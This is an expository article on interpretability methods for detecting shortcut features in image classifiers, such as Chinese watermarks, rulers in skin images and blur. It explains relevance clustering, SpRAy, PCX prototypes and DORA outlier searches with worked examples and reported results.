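If the table contains pictures of several classes, the neurons tend to group by class. If we add six pictures of benign moles without rulers to the example and compute each picture's relevances for its own class, the three melanoma neurons get six extra zeros in their columns. A neuron that is relevant only to the mole class has zeros for the six melanomas, so its cosine with the border neuron is 0 and its distance is 1. The ruler neuron is still only 0.43 from the border neuron. On the map, the ruler neuron would look like a normal member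 of the melanoma group, and the largest gap would be between the two classes.

Pahde and colleagues restrict each search to one class because they want the clusters to show different ways of reaching the same diagnosis.

The same neuron can also be a shortcut for one class and a sensible feature for another. In an ImageNet network, Achtibat and colleagues found that neuron 361 helped the network recognise safes by the watermarks on the pictures, and pumas by their whiskers. Relevances computed for "safe" and for "puma" distinguish these uses, while the neuron's activation on a given picture is the same whichever class is explained.

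However, a search can find only features that occur in the pictures of its class. ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images with eight classes, has colourful band-aids only in pictures of melanocytic nevi, which are benign moles. A search among its melanomas cannot find a band-aid shortcut, so every class needs its own search. Keeping only the largest relevance in each map also discards most of the evidence against a class. A neuron whose response lowers the melanoma score may show up only in a search of the class it supports.

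### What an outlier neuron contributes, and where

A point far from the others on the map is identified only by a number, such as neuron 910. Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation to find out what a neuron contributes to a prediction. An ordinary heatmap adds together the contributions of all the neurons in a layer, while their method produces a separate heatmap for any neuron or group of neurons.

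It does this with a small change to layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass starts from the class score as usual. At the chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every neuron to zero except the selected ones, and then continues down to the pixels. With *m* equal to 1 for the selected neurons and 0 for the rest, the rule becomes

$$R_j = \sum_k m_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k$$

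In the earlier worked example of layer-wise relevance propagation, the ruler neuron received a relevance of 2 out of a melanoma score of 6. To isolate this neuron's contribution, the method keeps that 2 and sets the other two neurons' relevances to zero. The heatmap then covers only the pixels that the ruler neuron used, and its values add up to 2, a third of the score.

A neuron's total relevance can differ from what an ordinary heatmap suggests. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, the heatmap for "dog" was brightest around the animal's eye, but the neuron for fur had contributed more than the neuron for eyes. The fur neuron's relevance was spread over many pixels, so none of them looked important.

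Selecting several neurons in the same layer shows what went through any of them, while selecting one neuron in each of several layers shows only what went through all of them. Stopping the backward pass at the layer below shows which simpler concepts a neuron used. In a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a neuron for animals on branches used neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This can help when an outlier neuron's concept is hard to name.

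The search can also start from an image. If an ordinary heatmap highlights a strange mark, the method can add up each neuron's relevance within that area and rank the neurons by the total. Achtibat and colleagues used this approach to trace the watermark on a picture of a safe to neuron 361 and several others.

### Which pictures show what a neuron is for

A heatmap shows how the network used a neuron in one picture, but a person needs several examples to name the neuron's concept. The usual method, activation maximization, picks the pictures that activate the neuron most. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization, which picks the pictures in which the neuron contributed most to the score of a class.

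The two can differ because a later layer can cancel a strong activation. Suppose one neuron responds to straight lines and another to hair, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first, then applies ReLU, a standard step in neural networks that sets negative values to zero.

| Picture | Line neuron | Hair neuron | Next neuron | Relevance of line neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
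| Hairy skin | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler on smooth skin | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the next neuron's relevance equals its activation and that neither lower neuron contributes to anything else. In the second picture, the line neuron then receives 3 and the hair neuron −1, which add up to 2. Activation maximization would illustrate the line neuron with the hairy skin, although the neuron's activation had no effect there. Relevance maximization would choose the ruler.

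Neuron 361 appeared to detect different things depending on whether pictures were chosen by activation or by relevance. The pictures that activated it most showed spider webs and whiskers, so a person would probably have called it a detector of thin white lines and not investigated further. The pictures in which it was most relevant mostly showed written characters, many of them watermarks.

Another VGG-16 neuron, number 350 of its layer, activated most on brightly coloured vehicles and coarsely patterned vegetables. Its relevance was highest for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the picture where its relevance was highest, an alligator, it was the second most relevant neuron in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the picture that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

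These are selected examples, but the general pattern is similar. When Achtibat and colleagues compared the top pictures under the two methods for all of VGG-16's convolutional neurons, the average overlap was below 30%. Some of this difference means little, because thousands of pictures may show a simple pattern such as red stripes equally well. They also found that, for one neuron in a ResNet, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11 across the positions of the neuron's map. At one strongly activating position, the correlation across pictures was 0.55.

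Relevance maximization also depends less on how the map is reduced to one number. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a neuron that the network used mainly for bow ties and neckties. Its top pictures included ties whether they were ranked by the sum or the maximum of its relevances. With activations, the maximum also gave ties, but the sum gave round orange shapes. Summing activations favours pictures where a weaker response covers a large area, and a tie fills only a small part of a picture. Someone who does not yet know what a neuron responds to cannot tell which way of reducing the map will suit it.

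Even well-chosen pictures can be misread, because they contain much besides the concept. This is a particular problem with skin images, which all show a lesion. Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each picture to the area the neuron can respond to and black out the parts with little relevance. They admit that, without this step, the bright red spot on a bird's head had distracted them from the stripes on its breast, which the neuron was responding to.

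They also tested the combined explanations, which show heatmaps for single neurons beside example pictures, on people recruited online. Five groups of 25 people each saw explanations from a different method and judged whether a black border around the picture had influenced the prediction. With the combined explanations, people recognised the influence in 89% of cases where it was present and ruled it out in 73% of cases where it was absent. The next best method, a common type of heatmap called Grad-CAM, scored 75% and 53%, compared with 50% on both for guessing.

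The participants knew to look for the border, so the study shows that these explanations help people confirm a suspicion. It did not test whether people would notice an artifact that nobody had mentioned. In a search for outliers, the clustering has to raise the suspicion by picking out a few neurons, out of a thousand, for people to inspect.

### Redundant neurons, and directions instead of neurons

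The clustering works only if the model uses several neurons in similar ways. Pahde and colleagues explicitly assume that the network has more neurons than it needs, so many of them are redundant. Without the colour neuron, the example table would have only a border neuron and a ruler neuron, 0.43 apart, and neither could be identified as the outlier. The same problem would arise in a large layer where every neuron had a separate use, because all the distances would be large and the ruler neuron would be one isolated point among hundreds.

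A concept may also be spread over several neurons, none of which stands out. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, have these relevances in the same six pictures:

| Picture | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The cosine between P and the border neuron is 0.95, the same as between the border and colour neurons. For Q it is 0.87, which is only slightly unusual. But P − Q is exactly the column of the ruler neuron, with a cosine of 0.57. A search that compares neurons would probably miss both P and Q, while one that included the direction P − Q would find the ruler.

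To compare directions instead of neurons, Pahde and colleagues multiply the table by a matrix that holds one direction in each column before computing the distances. The new table has one column per direction, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. They describe this extension, but they compare neurons in the outlier searches they report.

Choosing the directions is difficult because someone looking for an unknown artifact has no labelled examples from which to fit a concept activation vector, a direction that represents a known concept. They can instead use a method that derives directions from the activations alone, such as principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, while a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split activations into many rarely active features. Pahde and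 colleagues warn that factorization methods such as principal component analysis produce statistical groupings, so none of the directions is guaranteed to match the artifact.

Principal components also conflict with the assumption of redundancy, because their values are uncorrelated on the data used to compute them. If the table contains those same values, centred on their means, the cosine between any two columns is 0, so every direction is equally far from every other. The clustering can find an outlier only if the network uses some of the directions in similar ways.

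## What does clustering the samples show that clustering the neurons does not?

The search by relevance compares the columns of its table, which stand for neurons, whereas clustering the samples compares the rows, which stand for pictures. In the invented table of six melanomas, the rows for the first two pictures are (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Pictures 5 and 6, which contain rulers, are just as similar to each other, but the similarity between pictures 1 and 5 is only 0.61. The pictures therefore fall into two groups, and a person who looks at the smaller group will see a ruler in both pictures.

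Clustering the samples can reveal a shortcut that has no neuron of its own. In the earlier example, neurons P and Q both looked fairly normal, and the ruler appeared only in the direction P − Q. In the rows, the ruler pictures have the values (6, 0) and (7, 1) for P and Q, while the others have (3, 3) or (4, 4). Clustering the rows therefore separates the two kinds of picture without anyone having to choose a direction.

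Clustering the samples also shows which pictures the shortcut affects, and how many. Many methods for repairing the model require labels showing which training pictures contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender describe how to get these labels from the clusters instead of marking every picture by hand.

However, a row contains everything the network used in a picture, so a shortcut that contributes very little hardly changes the row. A search by columns could still find the shortcut's neuron.

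### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a pixel heatmap for every picture of a class, then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance within each cell, so each picture became a list of 400 numbers. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

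The method then builds a graph in which each picture has a link to its *k* nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar heatmaps. They set *k* to the logarithm of the number of pictures, which is about 6 for 400 pictures. The matrix *W* has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and the diagonal matrix *D* holds the number of links of each picture. The graph Laplacian is

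$$L = D - W$$

Its eigenvalues indicate how many clusters there are. To see why, give each picture *i* a number *x* and add up the squared differences across all links:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if linked pictures have the same number, so in a connected graph all pictures must have the same number. If the graph has two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, and *L* has two eigenvalues of zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

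Suppose the first three of five pictures are all linked to each other, and so are the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. Adding a link between pictures 3 and 4 joins the two groups and changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.52 to 2.31 still suggests two groups. Real clusters nearly always have some links between them, so the user looks for such a jump, called an eigengap.

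An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns each picture to a group, using the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. A person looks at a few pictures and heatmaps from each group and decides whether the model's way of recognising them makes sense.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They compared two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises local edge patterns in several areas of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network that had first learned from ImageNet. They were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks the pictures with a horse above those without one.)

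About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, because they came from the same online collection. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it relied on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other.

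Editing the pictures confirmed this. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

Neither clustering the photographs nor clustering the neural network's heatmaps revealed the tag. In both cases the eigenvalues suggested a single group. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a model that relies on it.

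The famous horse tag is weaker evidence that clustering samples can find unknown shortcuts than a second finding in the same paper. The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps by hand, and the model that used it was not a neural network. The second finding came from a neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes, which had unusually large eigengaps. One small group of these heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. An earlier manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this pattern.

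The cause was the way the researchers had padded the pictures. The network needed square inputs, so they had extended each picture by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced a plain blue strip. Filling the strip with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other replacement they tried. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue padding raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

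### Why pixel heatmaps need a shortcut to stay in place

The horse tag formed two groups instead of one, probably because shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same square moves the tag to different cells. An artifact that can appear anywhere is much harder to find. If a network relies on a ruler at the bottom left of one picture and at the top right of another, the two heatmaps share no bright cells. They may differ from each other as much as they differ from the heatmaps of pictures without rulers. A coarser grid helps only when the artifact's position shifts slightly.

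A blur or a colour cast covers the same pixels as the object, so the heatmap may highlight the object whether the network used the object itself or the blur or colour cast. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, trace this problem to pixel scores that combine contributions from several concepts. They split one VGG-16 heatmap for "basketball" into four parts, which showed the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. To do this, they looked for groups of directions in an intermediate layer that contribute strongly to the prediction, instead of directions along which the activations vary a lot.

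Relevances from inside the network help when a feature changes position or overlaps with another. A neuron that detects rulers can be relevant wherever the ruler is, and summing its relevance over all positions removes the location. Concepts that overlap in the picture may have different neurons in a later layer. Delzer and Bender point out that clustering these relevances can reveal strategies that a person could not recognise from heatmaps, but they found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

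### Clustering relevances inside the network

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to the relevances of intermediate layers. They also adapted it to ImageNet. Because reading the eigenvalues of all 1,000 classes is impractical, they scored how clearly each class splits into clusters and inspected the highest-scoring classes first.

The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. For points *x* on a line, with cluster means μ with index *k* and an overall mean μ, it amounts to

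$$R = \frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{x \in C_k} (x - \mu_k)^2}$$

A cluster with points at −1 and 1 and another with points at 9 and 11 have a score of 50/4, or 12.5. If the points spread out to −4 and 4 in the first cluster and to 6 and 14 in the second, the centres stay the same but the score drops to 50/64, or 0.78. Anders and colleagues averaged the score over several clusterings of each class.

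They first tested it with pixel heatmaps on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. They then coloured all the validation images to see whether the network relied on the colour. The score was high for six digits, and for five of those the network's accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero, so the method missed that shortcut.

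On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was a good indicator of which classes contained a likely shortcut. In the other two groups it was little better than chance. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained a likely shortcut, so a low score does not rule one out.

They compared the scores at different layers of VGG-16 for three classes. They then left out one cluster at a time to see which contributed most to the score.

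| Class | Where the score was highest | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Pixels | Almost identical computer-generated laptops on a white background |
| Mountain bike | Pixels | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Layer 4 | Men's upper bodies |

Anders and colleagues suggest that simple artifacts separate best at the pixel level and more complex ones deeper in the network. Three classes are not much evidence for a general rule, but they show that searching only one layer can miss something. The swimming trunks example also shows the risk of looking only at the most distinct cluster. The two clusters that contributed most contained valid pictures of trunks, and the upper bodies came third out of 32.

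Another of their experiments shows the limits of comparing samples by activation. They added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and ranked the aeroplane pictures by how far their activations lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. The ranking was hardly better than guessing at finding the pictures with the patch. The same method worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other objects falsely labelled "aeroplane", where it was the only feature that pointed to the label. Real aeroplane pictures contained many other clues, so the network could classify them without the patch.

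### Prototypes: the usual ways of reaching a class

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) also clusters relevances from inside the network, but its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), describes normal predictions as well as unusual ones.

For each training picture of a class, PCX computes the relevance of every neuron in a layer, adds it up over all positions and converts the results to shares of the total. This gives a vector ν for each picture. The method then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors, which describes them as several overlapping clouds of points:

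$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each cloud *i* has a weight λ, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its width in each direction. The centre is the prototype and represents one way the model reaches the class. Because the centre is an average rather than a real picture, PCX illustrates it with the closest training pictures. PCX also lists the neurons with the highest relevance at the centre and shows example pictures for each.

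When the model classifies a new picture, the logarithm of *p*(ν) measures how ordinary the prediction is, taking into account the covariance as well as the distance from the prototype. Suppose a concept's share of the relevance is 10 percentage points above the prototype's. That difference is unusual if the share has a standard deviation of 5 points within the cloud, because the picture is then two standard deviations from the centre, but it is ordinary if the standard deviation is 20 points.

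The difference ν − μ then shows what is unusual about the prediction. When the model recognised one flamingo, for example, it relied more on water and less on the colour red than the prototype would suggest. The bird was paler than most flamingos and had a lot of water around it.

### How a prototype can expose a common shortcut

An outlier search depends on the shortcut being unusual, whereas a person using prototypes reads a description of every cluster, including the largest. Suppose five of the six melanomas in the invented table have a ruler, and the ruler neuron's relevances are 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 0. Its cosine similarity to the border neuron rises from 0.57 to 0.85, so it stands out less. But in a single prototype for the class, the ruler neuron now ranks first, with an average of 36% of the relevance, compared with 33% for the border neuron and 30% for the colour neuron.

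Dreyer and colleagues found a real case in the ImageNet class "carton". With one prototype for the whole class, the most relevant concept was a pale grey watermark in Chinese characters across the entire picture. The class also had an outlier cluster of images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used features of the cat as evidence for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, the cat images got a separate prototype.

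Each class usually had eight prototypes. One prototype for "white wolf" relied heavily on fences, and two for "tennis ball" relied on dogs. For "milk can" and "red-breasted merganser", a duck, some prototypes relied on blur, because many of the training pictures were low-resolution. In this case, blur had its own neurons. Other prototypes revealed mislabeled pictures, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

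One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, was based mostly on uniforms. The pictures closest to it showed soldiers whose heads were outside the frame. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to cropping during training, which removed the helmet from pictures but kept the label.

Using more prototypes can reveal smaller groups of pictures. With one prototype for "fireboat", the closest pictures all showed boats spraying water, but with four, boats that were not spraying appeared separately. A rare shortcut can disappear into a larger cluster in the same way. However, more prototypes take more work to interpret. Eight for each ImageNet class makes 8,000, each with several concepts. More prototypes also leave fewer pictures for estimating each cloud. The covariance matrix for a layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 separate entries, while an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training pictures.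 Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there is little data.

### How well does the test for ordinary predictions work?

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on ImageNet animals, treating related species as stand-ins for different strategies within one class. They computed one prototype for each of eight related species, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how often new pictures matched the prototype of their own species. In a second test, they added pictures of five other species from the same family and measured how well the likelihood identified these as outliers. They repeated both tests with seven selections of species from each of seven animal families. The table compares relevances with maximum activations, averaged over several layers.

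| Test | Measure used | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prototype | Relevance | 56% | 67% | 71% |
| Correct prototype | Activation | 28% | 40% | 36% |
| Outliers (AUC) | Relevance | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Outliers (AUC) | Activation | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Guessing would score 12.5% on the first test and 0.5 on the second. Relevance did much better than activation, but the attribution method had to suit the task. With another common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the share of correct prototypes for EfficientNet fell from 71% to 50%. The tests also provide little direct evidence about shortcuts. Training teaches the network to tell two species of cat apart because they have different labels, but nothing teaches it to separate cartons with a watermark from cartons without one.

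The likelihood worked better on pictures from different datasets. For networks trained to recognise 200 kinds of bird, it distinguished bird pictures from unrelated ones with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three specialised methods. The plain distance to the nearest prototype, without covariance, scored nearly as high, at 0.97. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, one of the specialised methods did slightly better than PCX.

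In one failure, a VGG-16 network classified a blurry, unrelated picture as a "Windsor tie", and PCX rated the prediction as ordinary. Many training pictures of ties had a low resolution, so the network had learned to use blur as evidence of a tie, and blur was part of the prototype. The likelihood measures how closely a prediction matches the model's usual behaviour, so a prediction based on a shortcut will pass if the model usually relies on that shortcut. A developer therefore has to check that a prototype is sound before treating a match with it as evidence for a prediction.

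### Flood pictures from drones

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX beyond classifiers. It uses drone pictures of a flood and two networks, PIDNet, which marks the flooded area pixel by pixel, and YOLOv6, which draws boxes around cars. Each marked area or box counts as one prediction and gets its own relevance vector, so a picture with five cars can contribute five vectors.

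PIDNet also needed a new rule for propagating relevance. In some of its layers, one branch produces a signal and another produces a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the signal. Heydari and colleagues pass all the relevance to the signal because, they argue, the gate only adjusts the signal's strength.

The ten prototypes fitted for floods separated long, narrow floods from broad ones and from flooded streets. The four prototypes for cars corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The division by colour may partly reflect the choice of layer, since the relevances came from the first block of the network, where neurons tend to respond to simple features.

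The blurry cars made up 11% of the training samples. Their average relevance vector was almost the opposite of the average for all cars, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Heydari and colleagues propose warning the user whenever a new prediction falls into this group, because the network recognises these cars in an unusual way.

They also give an example of an individual error, in which YOLOv6 mistook a roof window for a white car. The prediction was closest to the prototype for white cars, but it relied far more than usual on a concept for the side windows of white vehicles, and PCX marked it as an outlier. This is a single example from what they call a pilot study, and they do not report how many of the network's errors PCX caught or how many correct detections it wrongly flagged.

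## What have outlier searches found in networks trained on ImageNet?

Bykov and colleagues used DORA to search three networks trained on ImageNet and CLIP's image encoder. In each network, they chose a layer at the end of the feature extractor, which developers often reuse for new tasks. They compared the layer's neurons by their responses to synthetic images, then used the Local Outlier Factor to flag a fixed share of the neurons as outliers.

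| Network | Neurons in the layer | Images per neuron | Steps per image | Share flagged | Neurons flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 5 | 500 | 1% | 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 5 | 500 | 1% | 13 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 5 | 150 | 1%, then 3.5% | 10, then 35 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 3 | 512 | 0.25% | 6 |

Bykov and colleagues write that the ResNet18 search found five outliers, but they list six. Six is probably correct, because the CLIP search also returned six, and 0.25% of 2,048 for CLIP equals 1% of 512 for ResNet18 (both are 5.12).

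### How to test whether a neuron detects text

The synthetic images of some flagged neurons contained shapes that looked like writing. To test whether these neurons responded to writing, Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet photographs and made a copy of each with seven random characters at a random position. One set of copies had common Chinese characters and another had Latin letters. Because the characters were random, a neuron could score well only if it responded to characters in general, not to a particular word.

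The score is again the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen picture with characters activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen picture without them. A neuron that also responds to other things in the photographs can score well below 1 even if adding characters always raises its activation. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 5 on three plain photographs, and 3, 4 and 7 on the copies with characters. The characters raise the activation by 2 every time, but the copy has the higher activation in only seven of the nine possible pairings of a copy with a plain photograph, so the AUC is 0.78.

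### Neurons for Chinese characters and Latin text

In ResNet18, the flagged neuron 154 had an AUC of 0.94 for Chinese characters, the highest in its layer. Bykov and colleagues looked through a million ImageNet training pictures and found Chinese watermarks in some of the ones that activated the neuron most. They did not identify an artifact for the other five flagged neurons.

The search flagged neuron 154 but missed six neighbouring neurons that also responded to Chinese characters. The researchers found these six by inspecting the neurons around it. On the map of the layer, sensitivity to the characters rose gradually towards this group, so there was no sharp boundary for an outlier detector to find.

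In MobileNetV2, the synthetic images for four of the 13 flagged neurons contained patterns typical of Chinese characters. These four also belonged to a larger group of neurons that responded to the characters in the test, although the number of flagged neurons in that group is given as three in one figure caption.

One of DenseNet121's ten outliers, neuron 768, detected Chinese characters. Its neuron for Latin text, number 427, appeared only after Bykov and colleagues raised the share of flagged neurons from 1% to 3.5%. Neuron 427 had an AUC of 0.84, and three of its neighbours also detected Latin text well. The looser threshold added 25 neurons to the list, and the paper identifies only neuron 427 among them as an artifact detector. A user who didn't already know about it would have had no reason to choose 3.5% over 2% or 5%.

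A neuron for Latin text is also less clearly an artifact detector. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) ran the same test on the output neurons of 20 ImageNet networks, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. The classes most sensitive to Latin characters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible clue, whereas those most sensitive to Chinese characters had no such connection with text.

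However, Latin text can be a shortcut for some classes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a network that associated the watermark of iStockphoto, a picture agency, with "granny smith", a kind of apple. The researchers noticed this when watermark text appeared in pictures they had altered to make the network more confident that it was seeing a granny smith. A neuron such as 427 could therefore be a legitimate feature for recognizing web sites but a spurious one for recognizing apples.

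### White backgrounds and rare concepts in CLIP

CLIP's strongest outlier, neuron 1865, responded mainly to white pictures and backgrounds. The other five outliers seemed to respond to rare but natural concepts, so Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that these neurons were undesirable. The researchers add in the appendix that it is hard to explain why these five stood out.

Whether the white-background neuron counts as an artifact detector depends on how people use CLIP. A shop that sorts its own product photographs, all taken on white, would get no information from the background. But if only some kinds of object in a collection appear in catalogue photographs, a classifier built on CLIP could learn to use the white background to identify them. Bykov and colleagues tested neither case.

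They also examined the map of the layer by hand and found a cluster of five neurons for explicit images, a cluster for money, and a group for places in Asia. The search had flagged none of the five explicit-image neurons. Such neurons may be unwelcome in a product, but they are not necessarily spurious.

### Where the Chinese watermarks come from

To see which classes the watermark neurons might affect, Bykov and colleagues gave ResNet18 the synthetic images made for neuron 154 and its neighbours. The network mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Synthetic images made for the output neurons of these classes contained similar patterns.

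*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) explains the first of these classes. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the validation pictures do. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, although its accuracy over all classes was 76%. In this case someone could have noticed a problem from the validation results, but only by checking the accuracy for this one class out of 1,000.

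*B-cos Networks* (2022) shows that watermarks carry information about other classes too. The researchers found a watermark neuron in another ImageNet network and looked at the 500 pictures that activated it most. These came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark narrows down the likely label.

To check whether networks use this information, Li and colleagues then put a transparent Chinese watermark at the centre of every ImageNet validation image. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50.

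Part of this drop could come from covering the object. The result for cartons is better evidence, since covering a carton should not make it easier to recognise. With the watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, and the average probability it gave to "carton" across all validation pictures rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

That rise is much smaller than the loss of accuracy, so many of the newly misclassified images were probably assigned to other classes. This fits *Mark My Words*, in which Bykov and colleagues found outputs that detect Chinese characters in nearly all 20 networks. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to the characters. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The scores of some other classes fell when the characters were present, so the absence of a watermark counted as evidence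 for those classes.

Larger training sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues tested versions of CLIP that classify pictures without further training on ImageNet, and found that the watermark raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a large collection of web pictures used to train some of these versions.

### Do the detectors survive further training?

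Developers often fine-tune networks trained on ImageNet, which means continuing their training on pictures for a new task. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, updating all of the network's weights. Neuron 427's AUC for Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. Neuron 768 also kept most of its ability to detect Chinese characters, and DORA still flagged both neurons.

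Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted, but they measured both scores on ImageNet photographs with added characters, not on X-rays. Although X-rays often carry letters, for instance to mark the left or right side of the body, the experiment does not show that neuron 427 responds to those letters or that any diagnosis depends on it.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that a pretrained model can pass on a shortcut. The researchers studied models that learn without class labels. Such a model turns each picture into a vector, and developers train a simple classifier on the vectors. If the model places two pictures close together because of an artifact, every classifier built on it may inherit the mistake.

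To find out why a model treats two pictures as similar, they used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. It explains the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their entries. For each entry *k* of the vector Φ, the method computes one heatmap for picture *x* and one for picture *x′*, then combines them:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

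The symbol ⊗ means that we compute a product for every pair of regions, one from each picture. Suppose two X-rays have the vectors (3, 1) and (4, 2), where the first entry comes entirely from printed text and the second from the lungs. Their similarity is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. The pair of text regions contributes 12 of this and the pair of lung regions contributes 2.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They built a COVID-19 classifier on top of it, using a large archive of X-rays without the disease and a small collection with both positive and negative cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. On the small collection alone, this fell to 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. There were only 25 of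 these, ten of them misdiagnosed, so the exact rate is uncertain. BiLRP attributed much of the similarity between positive cases to text-like annotations, which suggests a cause for the errors.

CLIP itself had the same weakness with ordinary photographs. It represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by matching differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, relied on the truck. With pictures of fish, however, all three models relied on the people in the picture rather than the fish. On a set of fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins, but by only two points for a network trained with labels.

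Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the training methods. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption, while a person at the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops that SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained to match. On this account, a feature can be useful for the task a model was trained on and become spurious when developers reuse the model for another task.

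### How many of the flagged neurons were artifact detectors?

In the table, a flagged neuron counts as an artifact detector if Bykov and colleagues identify it as one. The count includes CLIP's neuron for white backgrounds.

| Search | Flagged | Artifact detectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| DenseNet121, at 1% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
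| Total | 35 | 7 | 20% |

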